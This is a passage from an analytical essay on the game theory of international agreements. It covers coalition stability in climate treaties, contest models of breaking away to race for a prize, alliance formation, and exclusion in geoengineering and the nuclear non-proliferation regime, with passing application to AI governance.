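| 10 | 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Halving what each member gives up by showing restraint makes the outcome worse. Two members are then enough to make restraint worthwhile, so everyone else stays out and the total gain falls from 80 to 50. All ten join only when there is hardly anything to gain. Karp and Zhao conclude that in this model, agreements are "effective only when they are unimportant".

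They don't think the model describes real treaties. It assumes that members first see how many have joined and then do whatever is best for the group, whereas the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, fixed its targets in advance. A treaty that simply fixes an obligation in advance would do even worse, though. Each actor would have to pay 10 for a benefit of 3 however many others had joined, so nobody would join. (Kyoto dealt with this through a minimum number of participants.)

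Karp and Zhao propose that each member should either make its cut or pay a fine, and that the treaty should return nearly all of the money to the members in equal shares. In a larger agreement, a member gets back less of its own fine, so paying instead of cutting costs it more. Negotiators can then set the fine just high enough to make members cut when every country belongs. If any one country left, the others would find it cheaper to pay and would stop cutting, just as one member's departure from the four-actor coalition ends the restraint of all the others.

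All countries sign at some levels of the fine. But if one left, the remaining members would presumably want to raise the fine so that the cuts could resume, and a country that expected this would have less reason to stay.

### If the others would give up

The test for internal stability assumes that when one member leaves the grand coalition, the other nine keep cooperating. A member that expected them to stop cooperating would stay, because it would get 20 by staying and 0 by leaving. Chander and Tulkens used this expectation in the 1990s to argue that a climate agreement could include every country.

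Chander and Tulkens's solution is a version of the core, which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos define as every way of dividing the grand coalition's total that no group could improve on by leaving. What a group could get on its own depends on what everyone else does, so there are several versions of the core, based on different assumptions about the others' behavior. The gamma-core, which Chander and Tulkens used, assumes that those left behind act individually. The delta-core assumes that they form a single coalition.

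The grand coalition of ten passes the gamma test if each member gets 20, because no group would gain by leaving if the remaining members then acted separately. Three actors that left together would get nothing, since neither they nor anyone else would hold back. Four would get 8 between them instead of 80, and nine would get 153 instead of 180. The delta-core is empty because any actor could get 27 by leaving alone while the other nine stayed together, and a total of 200 cannot give ten actors 27 each.

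An actor's expectations can also fall between these extremes. A leaver gets 3 for every actor that keeps holding back, so an actor gains by leaving the grand coalition only if at least seven of the other nine keep holding back. An actor that expects either all nine or none to do so will stay if it puts the chance of all nine doing so at 74 percent or less.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos show that the core is not empty if players think that large coalitions among those left behind become less likely as the number of players grows. They argue that many outsiders would find it hard to coordinate. This is plausible when the outsiders have to build a coalition from nothing, but less so when one member leaves a working treaty, because the others already have rules, meetings and perhaps inspectors.

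A leaver might expect the agreement to dissolve because a coalition exists through the consent of all its members, and so lapses when one of them withdraws. Hart and Kurz gave this reason in 1983, as Bonifacio and colleagues recount. Bonifacio and colleagues call this expectation "myopic", whereas climate economists usually apply the word to a leaver that expects the others to carry on. States could write such a rule into a treaty, but most treaties continue after a member leaves. The NPT survived North Korea's departure, and the Paris climate agreement stayed in force after the United States left.

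Dissolving the agreement would also hurt the nine remaining members. They get 17 each if they carry on and nothing if they dissolve it, so they would lose 153 in total to punish one actor. A leaver that understands this has little reason to believe the threat. In the four-member coalition, the threat is credible because the other three would each lose 1 if they carried on, so it is in their own interest to stop.

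Repeating the game doesn't necessarily help. Grabisch and colleagues note that a credible punishment for every departure can sustain full cooperation in a game that goes on forever, but they doubt that states could easily apply one. Barrett ruled out punishments that all the countries would rather call off, and the agreements he modeled still achieved little when many countries were involved.

It is more believable that the remaining members would dissolve the agreement if the departure hurts them. If the nine who stay expect the leaver to use their restraint to win the race, they may prefer to resume racing, so the leaver cannot count on getting 27.

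### Following the chain of exits

A member might also expect some, but not all, of the others to leave. *Toward Farsightedly Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Osmani, 2011) traces this line of work to Harsanyi, who in 1974 criticised the existing theory of stable outcomes for leaving out foresight. His remedy was indirect dominance. Outcome B indirectly dominates outcome A if a chain of moves leads from A to B and every actor that moves prefers B to the situation just before its move. An actor may therefore accept a loss now if it expects later moves to make up for it.

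Chwe's *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* developed the idea for groups that form freely and cannot make binding contracts. Each group considers that another might react to its move, that a third might react to that, and so on without limit. Karp and Zhao apply the idea to treaties that countries join or leave one at a time. They look for a set of stable sizes where no chain of reactions leads from one stable size to another, but every other size has a chain leading to a stable one.

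In the ten-actor example, the smallest stable size is four. Coalitions of five, six or seven shrink to four because each member gets 5, 8 or 11 respectively, less than the 12 an outsider gets once only four members remain. A coalition of eight is also stable. Each member gets 14, but if one left, others would follow until four remained, and the first to leave would end up with 12.

The grand coalition of all ten actors is still not stable. A member that leaves can expect one more to follow, but the remaining eight will stay together, and each of the two outsiders then gets 24 instead of 20. But with twelve actors and the same costs and benefits, everyone would join, because twelve is the next stable size after eight.

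Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, find conditions that guarantee exactly one set of farsightedly stable agreements. These agreements can be much larger than those in some earlier models, but they are not always Pareto efficient, so a different agreement could sometimes make someone better off without making anyone worse off. With ten actors, for example, a coalition of four is inefficient because all ten would do better with eight members.

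The related paper *International environmental agreements: coordinated action under foresight* assumes that groups of countries can join or leave together, and finds that stable agreements are then always efficient. The ten-actor example suggests why. An outsider that joins a coalition of four alone drops from 12 to 5, but if four outsiders join together, each rises from 12 to 14. Efficiency doesn't require everyone to join, however. Once there are eight members, the last two actors would each lose 4 if both joined.

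Osmani applied farsighted stability to sixteen world regions, using costs and benefits from FUND, a model of the climate and the economy. He found that two separate coalitions could coexist and together include about two thirds of the regions. In his version of the model, outsiders don't emit more when members emit less, which removes one of the obstacles in the four-country example.

Farsighted stability depends on actors predicting every later move correctly, which is hard. It also requires a way to break cycles in which members keep leaving and being replaced. A member of the four-actor coalition gets 2, but it would get 12 if it left and an outsider took its place, so it might leave if it expected to be replaced. The replacement would have the same reason to leave, and the coalition might never settle. Karp and Zhao assume that countries find some way to break such cycles. Cycles may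 be less of a problem when members differ, because nobody could easily take the place of the United States or China in an AI agreement.

Dutta and Vohra (2016), in *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability*, also object that a chain of moves counts as long as every mover gains in the end, even if one of them could have made a better move. A member might therefore stay because it fears a chain of exits that sensible actors would never complete.

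Still, foresight describes the ten actors better than either simpler expectation. If one member leaves, another gains by following it, but the remaining eight gain by staying together. A leaver should therefore expect less than 27 but more than 0.

### The cost of leaving

Grabisch and colleagues also ask what happens if a country loses money or reputation by leaving. They model the formation of an agreement as a Markov process, in which the chance of the next step depends only on who currently belongs. The process starts with no agreement. Countries then join or leave one at a time, and the more a country would gain from a move, the more likely it is to make it. The process ends when no country wants to move.

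If there is no penalty for leaving, the process for the four countries always ends with a pair of vulnerable countries. The grand coalition sometimes forms along the way, but country 4 then leaves because this raises its payoff by 1.424. If the penalty for leaving is at least that large, country 4 stays and the grand coalition is stable. This is a large penalty, nearly a third of what country 4 earns without an agreement.

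But the pairs remain stable, because the exit cost gives the third vulnerable country no reason to join. Grabisch and colleagues calculate that the process still ends with a pair 81 percent of the time and with the grand coalition the other 19 percent.

It gets there only if country 4, which pollution doesn't harm, happens to join first. Country 4 gives up nothing while it is the only member. As the vulnerable countries join, it has to cut its emissions for their benefit, and the exit cost keeps it from leaving. It ends up with 3.08, compared with 4.50 without any agreement.

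Grabisch and colleagues correct this by dividing the total differently once the agreement has formed. Country 4 then gets 4.50, and each of the other three gives up about 0.47 to it. All three still do better than they would with a pair, so Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries should take the route that leads to the grand coalition. But country 4 only breaks even, so it has no incentive to start. The countries in the model also don't take this later division into account when they decide whether to join or leave.

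Similarly, in the ten-actor example, an exit penalty of 7 or more would keep all ten actors in the grand coalition once they had joined. But an agreement that began with four members would not grow, because each outsider would still get 12 by staying out and 5 by joining. Outsiders might even become more reluctant to join if they foresaw how hard it would be to leave. To bring them in, the members would need another measure, such as a penalty for staying out, a payment for joining, or a clause that keeps the treaty from taking effect until enough others have signed.

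## When a group breaks away to compete for the prize

In the ten-actor example, a member leaves to save the cost of restraint and hopes the others will still hold back. A member may also leave to win the prize, in which case it spends heavily instead of saving, and the others lose whatever it wins.

Economists study this with models of contests, in which actors spend resources to improve their chance of getting something they cannot all have. A contest success function is the rule that turns spending into chances. The most common one, which Gordon Tullock introduced, works like a lottery. A contestant's chance of winning equals its share of everything the contestants spend, so one that buys a third of the tickets wins one time in three. Nobody gets their spending back. (Gan's rule that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds is another contest success function.)

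### Five actors and a prize of 100

Suppose five equal actors can share a prize of 100 peacefully and get 20 each. If they compete instead, a side that spends *x* while its rivals spend *y* in total expects to end up with

100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

Each side keeps spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected winnings. With *m* equal sides, each spends 100(*m* − 1)/*m*² and has an expected net gain of 100/*m*².

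If one actor breaks away and the other four act as a single side, *m* is 2. Each side spends 25 and has a one-in-two chance of winning, so the leaver expects 50 − 25 = 25, which is 5 more than its peaceful share. The four also expect 25 in total, or 6.25 each. If the four then split up too, *m* is 5. Each actor spends 16 for a one-in-five chance of winning and expects to end up with 4.

Breaking away is therefore worthwhile only if the others are likely to stay together. An actor that expects the others either to stay fully united or to split up completely must put the chance of unity above 76 percent. It also has to leave alone, because two actors that left together would get 12.5 each against a united three.

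These figures depend on the actors being equal. Suppose one of the five gets twice as much out of every unit it spends. It can expect 44.4 if the other four unite against it and 30.9 if everyone competes alone, so an equal share of 20 would not keep it in the coalition, whatever it thinks the others will do. The others could offer it more and still gain. If they gave it 45, they would keep 13.75 each, compared with 2.8 each if they competed against it as a group.

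### Whether the others stay together

In *When does universal peace prevail?*, Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran (2006) analyse a more elaborate contest. They find that the grand coalition is efficient, since it shares the prize without spending anything on a fight, and that a single actor gains by leaving only if it expects no others to follow.

They then model what the others would actually do as a sequential game. One actor proposes a group, which forms if everyone in it accepts. One of the remaining actors then proposes another group, and so on until everyone is in a group. Each actor anticipates what later ones will do, and the only equilibrium is the grand coalition.

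Bloch and colleagues assume that doubling one's effort quadruples its cost. Members of a winning group share the prize equally, but each decides alone how much to contribute. With five actors and a prize of 100, a lone leaver makes an effort of 5, which costs it 12.5. Each of the other four would receive a quarter of the prize, so each contributes a quarter as much effort as the leaver, and the two sides are evenly matched. The leaver's expected payoff is half the prize minus its cost, or 37.5. The four expect 11.7 each. If they split up, they would each expect 12, even though they would fight harder. The next actor to propose therefore prefers to compete alone, as do all the rest, and the first leaver ends up with 12 instead of 37.5. The first actor foresees this, so it proposes that all five share.

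Universal peace therefore depends here on the difference between 11.7 and 12. *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests* (Sánchez-Pagés, 2007) studies a similar game with linear costs, where each unit of effort costs as much as the last. With linear costs, the four get exactly 4 each whether they stay together or split up, and the game ends with one actor against all the others. The five-actor example ends the same way, though it is simpler than either model because each side acts as a single actor.

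| Version, with five actors and a prize of 100 | Leaver against a united four | Each of the four | Everyone alone | Outcome of the sequential game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-actor example: linear costs, each side acts as one | 25 | 6.25 | 4 | One against four |
| Sánchez-Pagés: linear costs, each member chooses its own effort | 64 | 4 | 4 | One against four |
| Bloch and colleagues: rising costs, each member chooses its own effort | 37.5 | 11.7 | 12 | All five share |

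In the first row, the first leaver can count on 25 because the other four do better by staying together. A second leaver would get 11.1 if the remaining three stayed together. But those three would get only 3.7 each, less than the 4 they would get if everyone competed alone, so their group would fall apart and the second leaver would also get 4.

The table also shows how much the leaver gains when its opponents free-ride on one another. When the four coordinate their spending, they compete harder, and this is also true with rising costs. A formula in the paper by Bloch and colleagues puts the leaver's payoff at 22.2 against four opponents who coordinate, compared with 37.5 against four who don't. If there were only three or four actors, it would gain nothing by leaving. Members could discourage a breakaway by agreeing in advance that those who remain will run a joint programme if anyone leaves.

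Examples from Sánchez-Pagés suggest that moderate friction among members can protect an agreement that easy cooperation would not, though he has no general proof of this. In his model, quarrels waste part of the prize when many actors share it. In one example, five actors who share get 9 each instead of 20. If one left and the other four stayed united, the leaver would get 79 and the four would get 1.1 each. But the four would each get 4 by competing alone, so they would split up. Anyone thinking of leaving expects this, and stays because 9 is better than 4. If sharing wastes so much that members of the grand coalition get less than 4, everyone competes alone from the start.

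The losers in these models get nothing whoever wins, but in a race for a powerful technology they may care a great deal who wins. Bloch and colleagues cover this with a second model, in which actors prefer different policies along a line and the winner imposes its own. The grand coalition settles on the midpoint. The actors at the two ends have the most reason to dislike that compromise, but even they gain by leaving only if the others stay together and fail to coordinate their efforts. If the others do coordinate, an actor at the end of the line never gains by leaving. The proof of this assumes that an actor's loss grows in proportion to its distance from the chosen policy, and Bloch and colleagues could not extend it to actors nearer the middle.

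Bloch and colleagues were uneasy that the grand coalition survived so well in their model, since real conflicts are common, and they suggested that group identity might explain the difference. A simpler explanation may be that their actors are identical, fight only once and can trust a winning group to divide the prize as promised. Bloch and colleagues also consider only departures by single actors. By their formula, two of five actors who left together would get 21.9 each if the other three stayed united, slightly more than the 20 they would get by staying. The threat of collapse would stop this pair as well, because the other three would do slightly better apart, at 15.6 each instead of 15.3. This difference is also small, and I would not expect real governments to calculate so finely. A state considering a breakaway would learn more by asking whether the others have a common enemy and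 a working organisation.

### When a contest could destroy everything

A shared hazard makes breaking away less attractive. If any contest in the five-actor example destroys everything with probability *q*, while peaceful sharing carries no such risk, a leaver that faces a united four now expects 25(1 − *q*). This is more than its peaceful share of 20 only if *q* is below 0.2. Above that level, an actor prefers its peaceful share even if it is sure the others will stay together.

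But each actor decides based on its own estimate of the danger. An actor that puts *q* at 30 percent expects 17.5 from a contest and stays, while one that puts it at 10 percent expects 22.5 and leaves. It takes only one such optimist to start the contest, and the other four then face the danger whatever they believe.

The threshold of 20 percent depends heavily on what the actors stand to gain and lose:

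| Change to the example | A lone leaver gains if it thinks *q* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| A catastrophe also costs each actor 100 that it already has | 4% |
| The agreement delays the technology, so the shared prize is worth only 50 | 60% |
| The leaver gets twice as much out of its spending | 55% |
| The other four don't coordinate their spending | 69% |

The second row describes an actor that has a lot to lose besides the prize, such as a prosperous state that takes the risk of extinction seriously. The third row matters for any agreement to halt a technology instead of developing it jointly, because members must fear catastrophe much more to stay in such an agreement.

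Danger can also weaken the threat that holds a grand coalition together. In the version by Bloch and colleagues, none of the five members leaves, because the other four would respond by splitting up and competing alone, which gives them 12 each instead of the 11.7 they would get by staying together. Suppose that a contest between two sides carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a contest among five carries 15 percent. The four would then stay together after a departure, because they would get 10.5 each that way and 10.2 each apart. The leaver could expect about 34, compared with its peaceful share of 20. The more the remaining members fear a wider race, the less believable it is that they would start one if a member left.

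### Dividing the prize after a joint victory

Actors that cannot get everyone to agree may form an alliance to beat the rest. Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, studies three contestants with fixed strengths. Two of them ally against the third only if the contest has increasing returns, which means roughly that the pair is more likely to win by combining their strength than either of them would be to win if all three competed separately. The alliance tends to consist of the two weaker contestants. Laggards in a technology race might have the same reason to pool their research if a project needs a minimum amount of equipment or talent to have a real chance.

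Allies deciding how hard to fight also have to think about what happens after they win. *Olson VS. Coase* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2003) models two allies that defeat a third contestant and then fight each other for the prize. Its examples include the United States and the Soviet Union, which fought Nazi Germany together and then became Cold War rivals, and revolutionary coalitions that broke up after taking power.

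The table below shows the results for three equal contestants with rising costs and a prize of 100. The middle row comes from the model by Bloch and colleagues, which has the same costs and rule for winning.

| Arrangement | Each ally gets | The third contestant gets |
|---|---|---|
| All three compete alone | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Two ally and share the prize peacefully | 21.9 | 37.5 |
| Two ally and fight each other if they win | 15.1 | 41.2 |

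Free-riding between the allies lowers each one's expected payoff by only 0.3, while the prospect of a second fight lowers it by another 6.8. After a joint victory, each ally has an even chance of winning the prize but uses up part of its value in the fight, so reaching that stage is worth 37.5 to each. Each ally therefore puts less effort into the first contest, and the alliance wins only 46 percent of the time. If three equal contestants all fought alone, any two of them would together win 67 percent of the time.

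Esteban and Sákovics checked numerically whether differences in strength would change this, and found that one contestant may want an alliance but no two ever want the same one. Even equal allies that would each be fairly content with the other's victory do slightly worse together than apart, unless their interests coincide completely.

Real alliances are common, so these models must leave something out. Bloch's (2010) survey, *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, calls this puzzle the "paradox of alliance formation". Increasing returns are one answer. Garfinkel (2004) argues that they may not be necessary, because free-riding within an alliance can benefit its members by reducing how much they each waste on the contest.

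*Sequential Formation of Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2019) models a contest for an indivisible prize. No promise to share the prize is binding, so members of the winning alliance always fight each other for it. If allies' efforts reinforce one another strongly enough, exactly two alliances form. The larger one forms first, and its members do better than those of the smaller one. The grand coalition, which would include everyone, doesn't form because its members would still have to fight each other for the prize. With linear costs, five members fighting over a prize of 100 would net 4 each on average, the same as with no alliance.

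The whole gain from peace in the five-actor example, from 4 to 20 each, therefore depends on the members believing that the prize will be divided as promised. A promise to share a technology after a joint victory is hard to believe if the project leaves one partner with the only working copy, or with enough of a military lead to ignore the others. Partners that doubt the promise contribute less and have a reason to keep their own programmes.

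Bloch reports an early estimate that only 27 percent of allies fulfilled their commitments to help in war. Later researchers, who took account of the exact conditions in each treaty, put the figure near 75 percent. A promise to share a decisive technology may be harder to keep, because the winner would give up an advantage over its former partners when it needs them least.

What the partners want from the technology also matters. A medical discovery loses little of its value when others use it. Sánchez-Pagés points out that if everyone wants the same good and sharing doesn't diminish it, there is no reason to fight over it. But military superiority is worth having only while others lack it, so partners cannot share it by giving each member a copy of the technology. They would have to agree to control it jointly or do without it.

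## Why members keep others out

In the ten-actor example, coalition members would accept anyone who wanted to join, because each entrant that holds back gives every existing member another 3 and takes nothing from them. Members have a reason to refuse an entrant that would claim part of a limited prize or use its vote to change what the coalition does.

The economist Sang-Seung Yi compared open and exclusive membership in *Stable Coalition Structures with Externalities* (1997). He found that for identical actors, the effect of the rule depends on whether a coalition helps or hurts outsiders. If it helps them, open membership rarely brings everyone in, as in the ten-actor example. If it hurts them, they all want to join, and open membership can produce the grand coalition. A coalition that hurts outsiders usually stops growing earlier when entrants need the members' consent, because each new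 member dilutes the others' advantage over outsiders.

### A share of the prize

The political scientist William Riker gave the classic argument for small coalitions in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). He argued that when one side can gain only what the other loses, a coalition should be just large enough to win. Suppose five equal actors want a prize of 100 and any three of them can seize it. Three members splitting it equally get 33.3 each. A fourth member would reduce each share to 25 and a fifth to 20, and neither would add anything, because three are enough to win. Riker expected larger coalitions where actors are unsure how much support they need.

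This argument assumes that the losers accept defeat. If the two excluded actors can fight back as a team, they create the two-sided contest described earlier, in which each side expects 25. The three members then expect 8.3 each, compared with 20 each if all five had shared. So a minimum-size coalition is attractive only if its members can hold on to what they win.

### A say over the thermostat

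Members may also exclude others when there is no prize to divide. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, most likely with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. If any country did this, it would affect all countries, but in different ways, so countries would disagree about how much to do.

Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, used climate model results to study a "global thermostat setting game". They think a small actor probably could not keep up global cooling if world powers harmed by it intervened. A strong enough coalition might be able to, and would choose the level of cooling that best suited its own members. According to Rickels, Quaas and colleagues (2018), in *Turning the Global Thermostat*, "strong enough" meant having at least 50 percent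 of the world's population or economic output.

Ricke and her colleagues found that members want the smallest coalition that is still above that threshold. According to Solar Daily's report on the study, outsiders would want to join so that they could change the target temperature, and a coalition that had begun cooling the planet would have an incentive to keep them out permanently. In agreements to cut emissions, by contrast, members try to bring in outsiders who would rather free-ride.

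Suppose five equally powerful actors prefer cooling levels of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10. Any three are enough to act, and a coalition adopts the average of its members' preferred levels. Each actor's loss is the squared distance between the actual level and its preferred level. The table labels each actor by its preferred level.

| Coalition | Level | Actor 0 loses | Actor 2 loses | Actor 4 loses | Actor 6 loses | Actor 10 loses | Total |
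|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 and 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 88 |
| 0, 2, 4 and 6 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 49 | 69 |
| All five | 4.4 | 19 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 31 | 59 |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 36 | 60 |

The coalition of actors 0, 2 and 4 has a joint loss of 8. Admitting actor 6 would raise the joint loss of the original three to 11. Actor 6 wants to join because its own loss would fall from 16 to 9. Actor 4 would welcome it, but actors 0 and 2 would refuse.

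Under open membership, actor 6 would join anyway and actor 10 would follow. Nobody would then leave, because a leaver would still live with the level the others chose but lose any influence over it. The grand coalition is therefore stable here, whereas in the ten-actor example every member had a reason to leave it.

Actor 6 could also offer to pay the members to let it in. It gains 7 by joining and the three members lose 3 in total, so a payment of 4, suitably divided among them, would leave everyone better off. An extra member of Riker's winning coalition creates no such surplus, because whatever it receives comes out of the others' shares.

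The harm from exclusion depends on who the members are. A coalition of 2, 4 and 6 excludes two actors but chooses a level of 4, which is almost as good for the five actors as a group as the level they would choose together. Either coalition of three could last once formed, because no other group could take over and make all its members better off. Actor 2 prefers the coalition with 0 and actor 4 prefers the one with 6, so the outcome depends largely on which of them organises first.

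Rickels and colleagues, including Ricke and Moreno-Cruz, reached a more hopeful conclusion. The 2013 study assumed that every country likes today's climate best, so countries' preferred levels of cooling were similar and members gained little by keeping others out. The later study instead estimated how economic output varies with temperature and rainfall worldwide, and found that output is highest at an average of about 14°C. By this estimate, cold countries such as Russia and Canada gain from some warming, while hot countries may want a lot of cooling.

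Many countries would not gain enough from cooling the planet to do it on their own, but a small group would gain from far more cooling than is best for the world and could afford to provide it. Several other countries therefore have strong reasons to join a coalition to limit the cooling. Rickels and colleagues expect the resulting amount to be close to the level that maximises world output.

This prediction rests partly on their assumption that countries could carry out only a level that benefits the world on balance, because the winners could then compensate the losers. A coalition willing and able to ignore losses elsewhere would not face this limit. Wider disagreement also increases how much members gain from keeping others out and how much outsiders want to get in. Both studies are simulations, and no coalition has yet tried to set the planet's temperature, so neither prediction has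 been tested in practice.

Ricke and colleagues also assume that non-members cannot deploy the technology, as McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Climate Agreements under The Threat of Solar Geoengineering*. This assumption matters more for dangerous technologies. Without it, a single country that wanted a lot of cooling could provide it cheaply and impose it on everyone. Economists call such a country a free driver. In the five-actor example, actor 10 would raise the level to 10 whatever the coalition had decided, and the total loss would be 216, so keeping actor 10 out of the coalition would protect nobody.

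The economist Martin Weitzman proposed that countries set the level of cooling by a supermajority vote. Finus and Furini (2022) object that he does not explain why countries would accept this rule, or what the majority could do about those that rejected it. McEvoy and colleagues instead consider an agreement to cut emissions. Less warming reduces the amount of cooling sought by the free driver, the country that wants the most. Countries that fear too much cooling therefore have an extra reason to join and make deeper cuts. If this incentive is strong enough, the agreement is larger and more ambitious than it would be without the threat. Members of a coalition on a dangerous technology might likewise do better to reduce an outsider's need for the technology than to exclude the outsider.

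### The nuclear cartel

Any state may join the NPT if it gives up nuclear weapons, but the treaty recognises only five nuclear powers and allows no more. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, describes the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as a cartel that invited France and China to join. He asks what terms such a cartel would offer other states.

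In his model, the other states come in pairs of rivals. A state that arms alone gains influence worth *z* and pays *c* for its weapons, while its unarmed rival loses *z*. If both arm, each pays *c* and gains nothing. The cartel offers a reward *a* for joining and threatens a punishment *d* for staying out. A state that joins while its rival stays out gets *a* − *z*, and if it stays out too it gets −*c* − *d*. It therefore joins if

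*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*

The condition is the same if the rival joins. States need larger rewards if they have dangerous rivals or can easily afford a weapons programme.

A treaty offers everyone the same terms, which saves on negotiation but overpays states that would have joined for less. Suppose ten states need rewards of 1 to 10, respectively, to join. The cartel values each state's restraint at 10, and every negotiation costs it 2.5. A treaty with a reward of 3 brings in the first three states for 9 in rewards. Extending it to the fourth would mean paying all four states 4 each, or 16, which is 7 more. A separate deal with the fourth state costs 6.5, including negotiation. The cartel therefore signs separate deals with the fourth to seventh states. The eighth would cost 10.5, more than its restraint is worth, so the cartel leaves out the last three.

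Verdier sees the same pattern in the treaty's history. Mexico, Senegal and others ratified it quickly. South Korea tried to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for a bomb. It gave up after the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor and promised to keep American troops there. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed.

The model also gives a reason not to force reluctant states in. If a cheat escapes detection with probability *q*, the punishment needed to deter it is

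*s* = (*z* − *c*)*q*/(1 − *q*) + *d*

Harsher treatment of outsiders (a larger *d*) leads states to join that find it harder to give up weapons and are more tempted to cheat once inside, so the cartel must also threaten cheats more severely. Poor inspections require still harsher threats. When *q* rises from 50 to 80 percent, the first part of the formula quadruples.

Verdier tested these ideas against the dates when up to 157 countries ratified the treaty. A country in a long-running rivalry with another was 41 percent less likely to ratify in a given year than a similar country without one. A superpower's promise to defend a country raised its chance of ratifying by 71 percent. Larger and richer countries took longer to ratify, as the model predicts. But members of the Rio Pact, which covers the United States and much of Latin America, were less likely to ratify despite their American guarantee.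 Verdier has no ready explanation.

We cannot tell from Verdier's data whether the cartel had given up on a state or the state would have refused any offer. Most of the states he describes as excluded were closer to holdouts, because the treaty was open to them. The cartel denied them membership as recognised nuclear powers and did not make them an offer good enough to change their minds.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that nuclear weapons would have spread widely if the United States and the Soviet Union had not colluded to coerce some states. The superpowers could manage this only because most other states accepted the treaty as a bargain and complied voluntarily. Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the superpowers' early experience of proliferation, which had disrupted their own alliances. They found support for this theory in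 data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found.

Nuclear exporters have a separate organization, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven states, including both superpowers, set it up in 1975, a year after India surprised them by exploding a nuclear device. Its members agree on a list of nuclear materials and equipment whose export they will control, and by 2008 they had admitted 38 more states. To restrict buyers, the group has to be open to suppliers, since a single exporter outside it could sell what the members withhold.

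The members soon fell out. The United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium supply, while France, Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to sell plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. The group did not meet for thirteen years and left its export list unchanged. During that time South Africa built a nuclear device, and Iraq hid a weapons programme that employed 7,000 people. The discovery of Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War helped persuade France and Germany to cooperate again, and the group added thousands of items to its controls.

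Verdier found that countries ratified the NPT at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991, when the suppliers were divided. This fits his theory, but the suppliers' group revived just as the Cold War ended. Verdier dropped his measure of the Cold War's end from this test because the two overlapped, so the test cannot separate their effects. The episode also exposes a weakness in his model, which treats the cartel as a single actor. If a cartel's members disagree or compete for customers, outsiders can get the technology without joining.

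### Starting with the committed

Exclusion may be temporary. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) observes that many international organisations start with far fewer members than their founders eventually want, and argues that this can be a rational strategy. The states most committed to cooperation first agree on demanding terms, then admit others once they are ready to accept those terms.

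Suppose the numbers in the five-actor example stand for how strict a safety rule each actor wants. If all five write the rule together, they settle on 4.4. If actors 6 and 10 start without the rest, they settle on 8. If any change needs every member's consent, later entrants cannot weaken the rule. But actor 4 would have to accept a rule twice as strict as it wants, so it will join only if membership brings it something else of value. Requiring every member's consent would also make the rule hard to tighten later.

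Evidence suggests that broad membership need not weaken an agreement. Gilligan (2004) points out that the founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) admitted India, then one of the world's most protectionist countries, and that the International Monetary Fund did not limit membership to supporters of stable exchange rates. He argues that an agreement need not sacrifice depth for breadth when each member can take on a different level of obligation. The few studies that compare agreements have found little sign of such a trade-off. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (2021) suggests that it may develop later, as an organisation gains members, and examines GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, because both work by consensus.

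Members can tolerate different obligations more easily in trade than in a race with a shared hazard. One country's high tariffs don't cancel the benefit of low tariffs elsewhere, but one unsafe project could destroy what all the careful members have protected. This is a reason to insist on strict terms for everyone, but not to leave out a capable actor, which would then face no terms at all. Starting with the committed actors is safest when the others are years away from the technology and can be admitted in time.

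### How outsiders respond

Small coalitions can also decide faster, since fewer governments have to agree, and keep secrets better. If each member has a 5 percent chance of leaking a dangerous design in a given year, and leaks are independent, three members have a 14 percent chance of at least one leak and ten members have a 40 percent chance. These advantages make a coalition of democracies look attractive in AI, for example. The main danger is that outsiders will respond by working against it.

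Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, ask what would happen if a country could reverse another's cooling, either by neutralising the particles or by releasing something that warms the planet. Neither technology exists yet. In their model, a country's loss grows with the square of its distance from its preferred temperature, and its costs grow with the square of its own intervention. The table applies their formulas to two countries whose preferences come from an illustration in the paper. Country A is hot and wants 6°C of cooling, while country B is cooler and wants no change. The table also assumes that the benefits of getting the temperature right weigh three times as heavily as the costs of intervening.

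| Outcome | Change in temperature | A loses | B loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cools and B cannot respond | −4.5°C | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| A cools and B warms | −2.6°C | 23.5 | 13.2 |
| Both agree to do nothing | 0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| Both choose the cooling together | −2.8°C | 5.5 | 4.2 |

If B cannot respond, A has no reason to give it a say, because sharing control would raise A's loss from 4.5 to 5.5. Once B can respond, acting alone leads to a clash in which A cools by 10.3°C, B warms by 7.7°C, and both do far worse than under either agreement. A would then be better off sharing control, but B would still prefer an agreement to do nothing, so they might not settle on joint control. Heyen and colleagues find that the ability to respond can lead to cooperation, a moratorium or a clash, depending on how far apart the countries' preferences are.

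Members should judge an outsider by what it could do in the future. A state that is harmless when a coalition forms may later acquire a way to fight back, and being excluded may make it try harder to do so.

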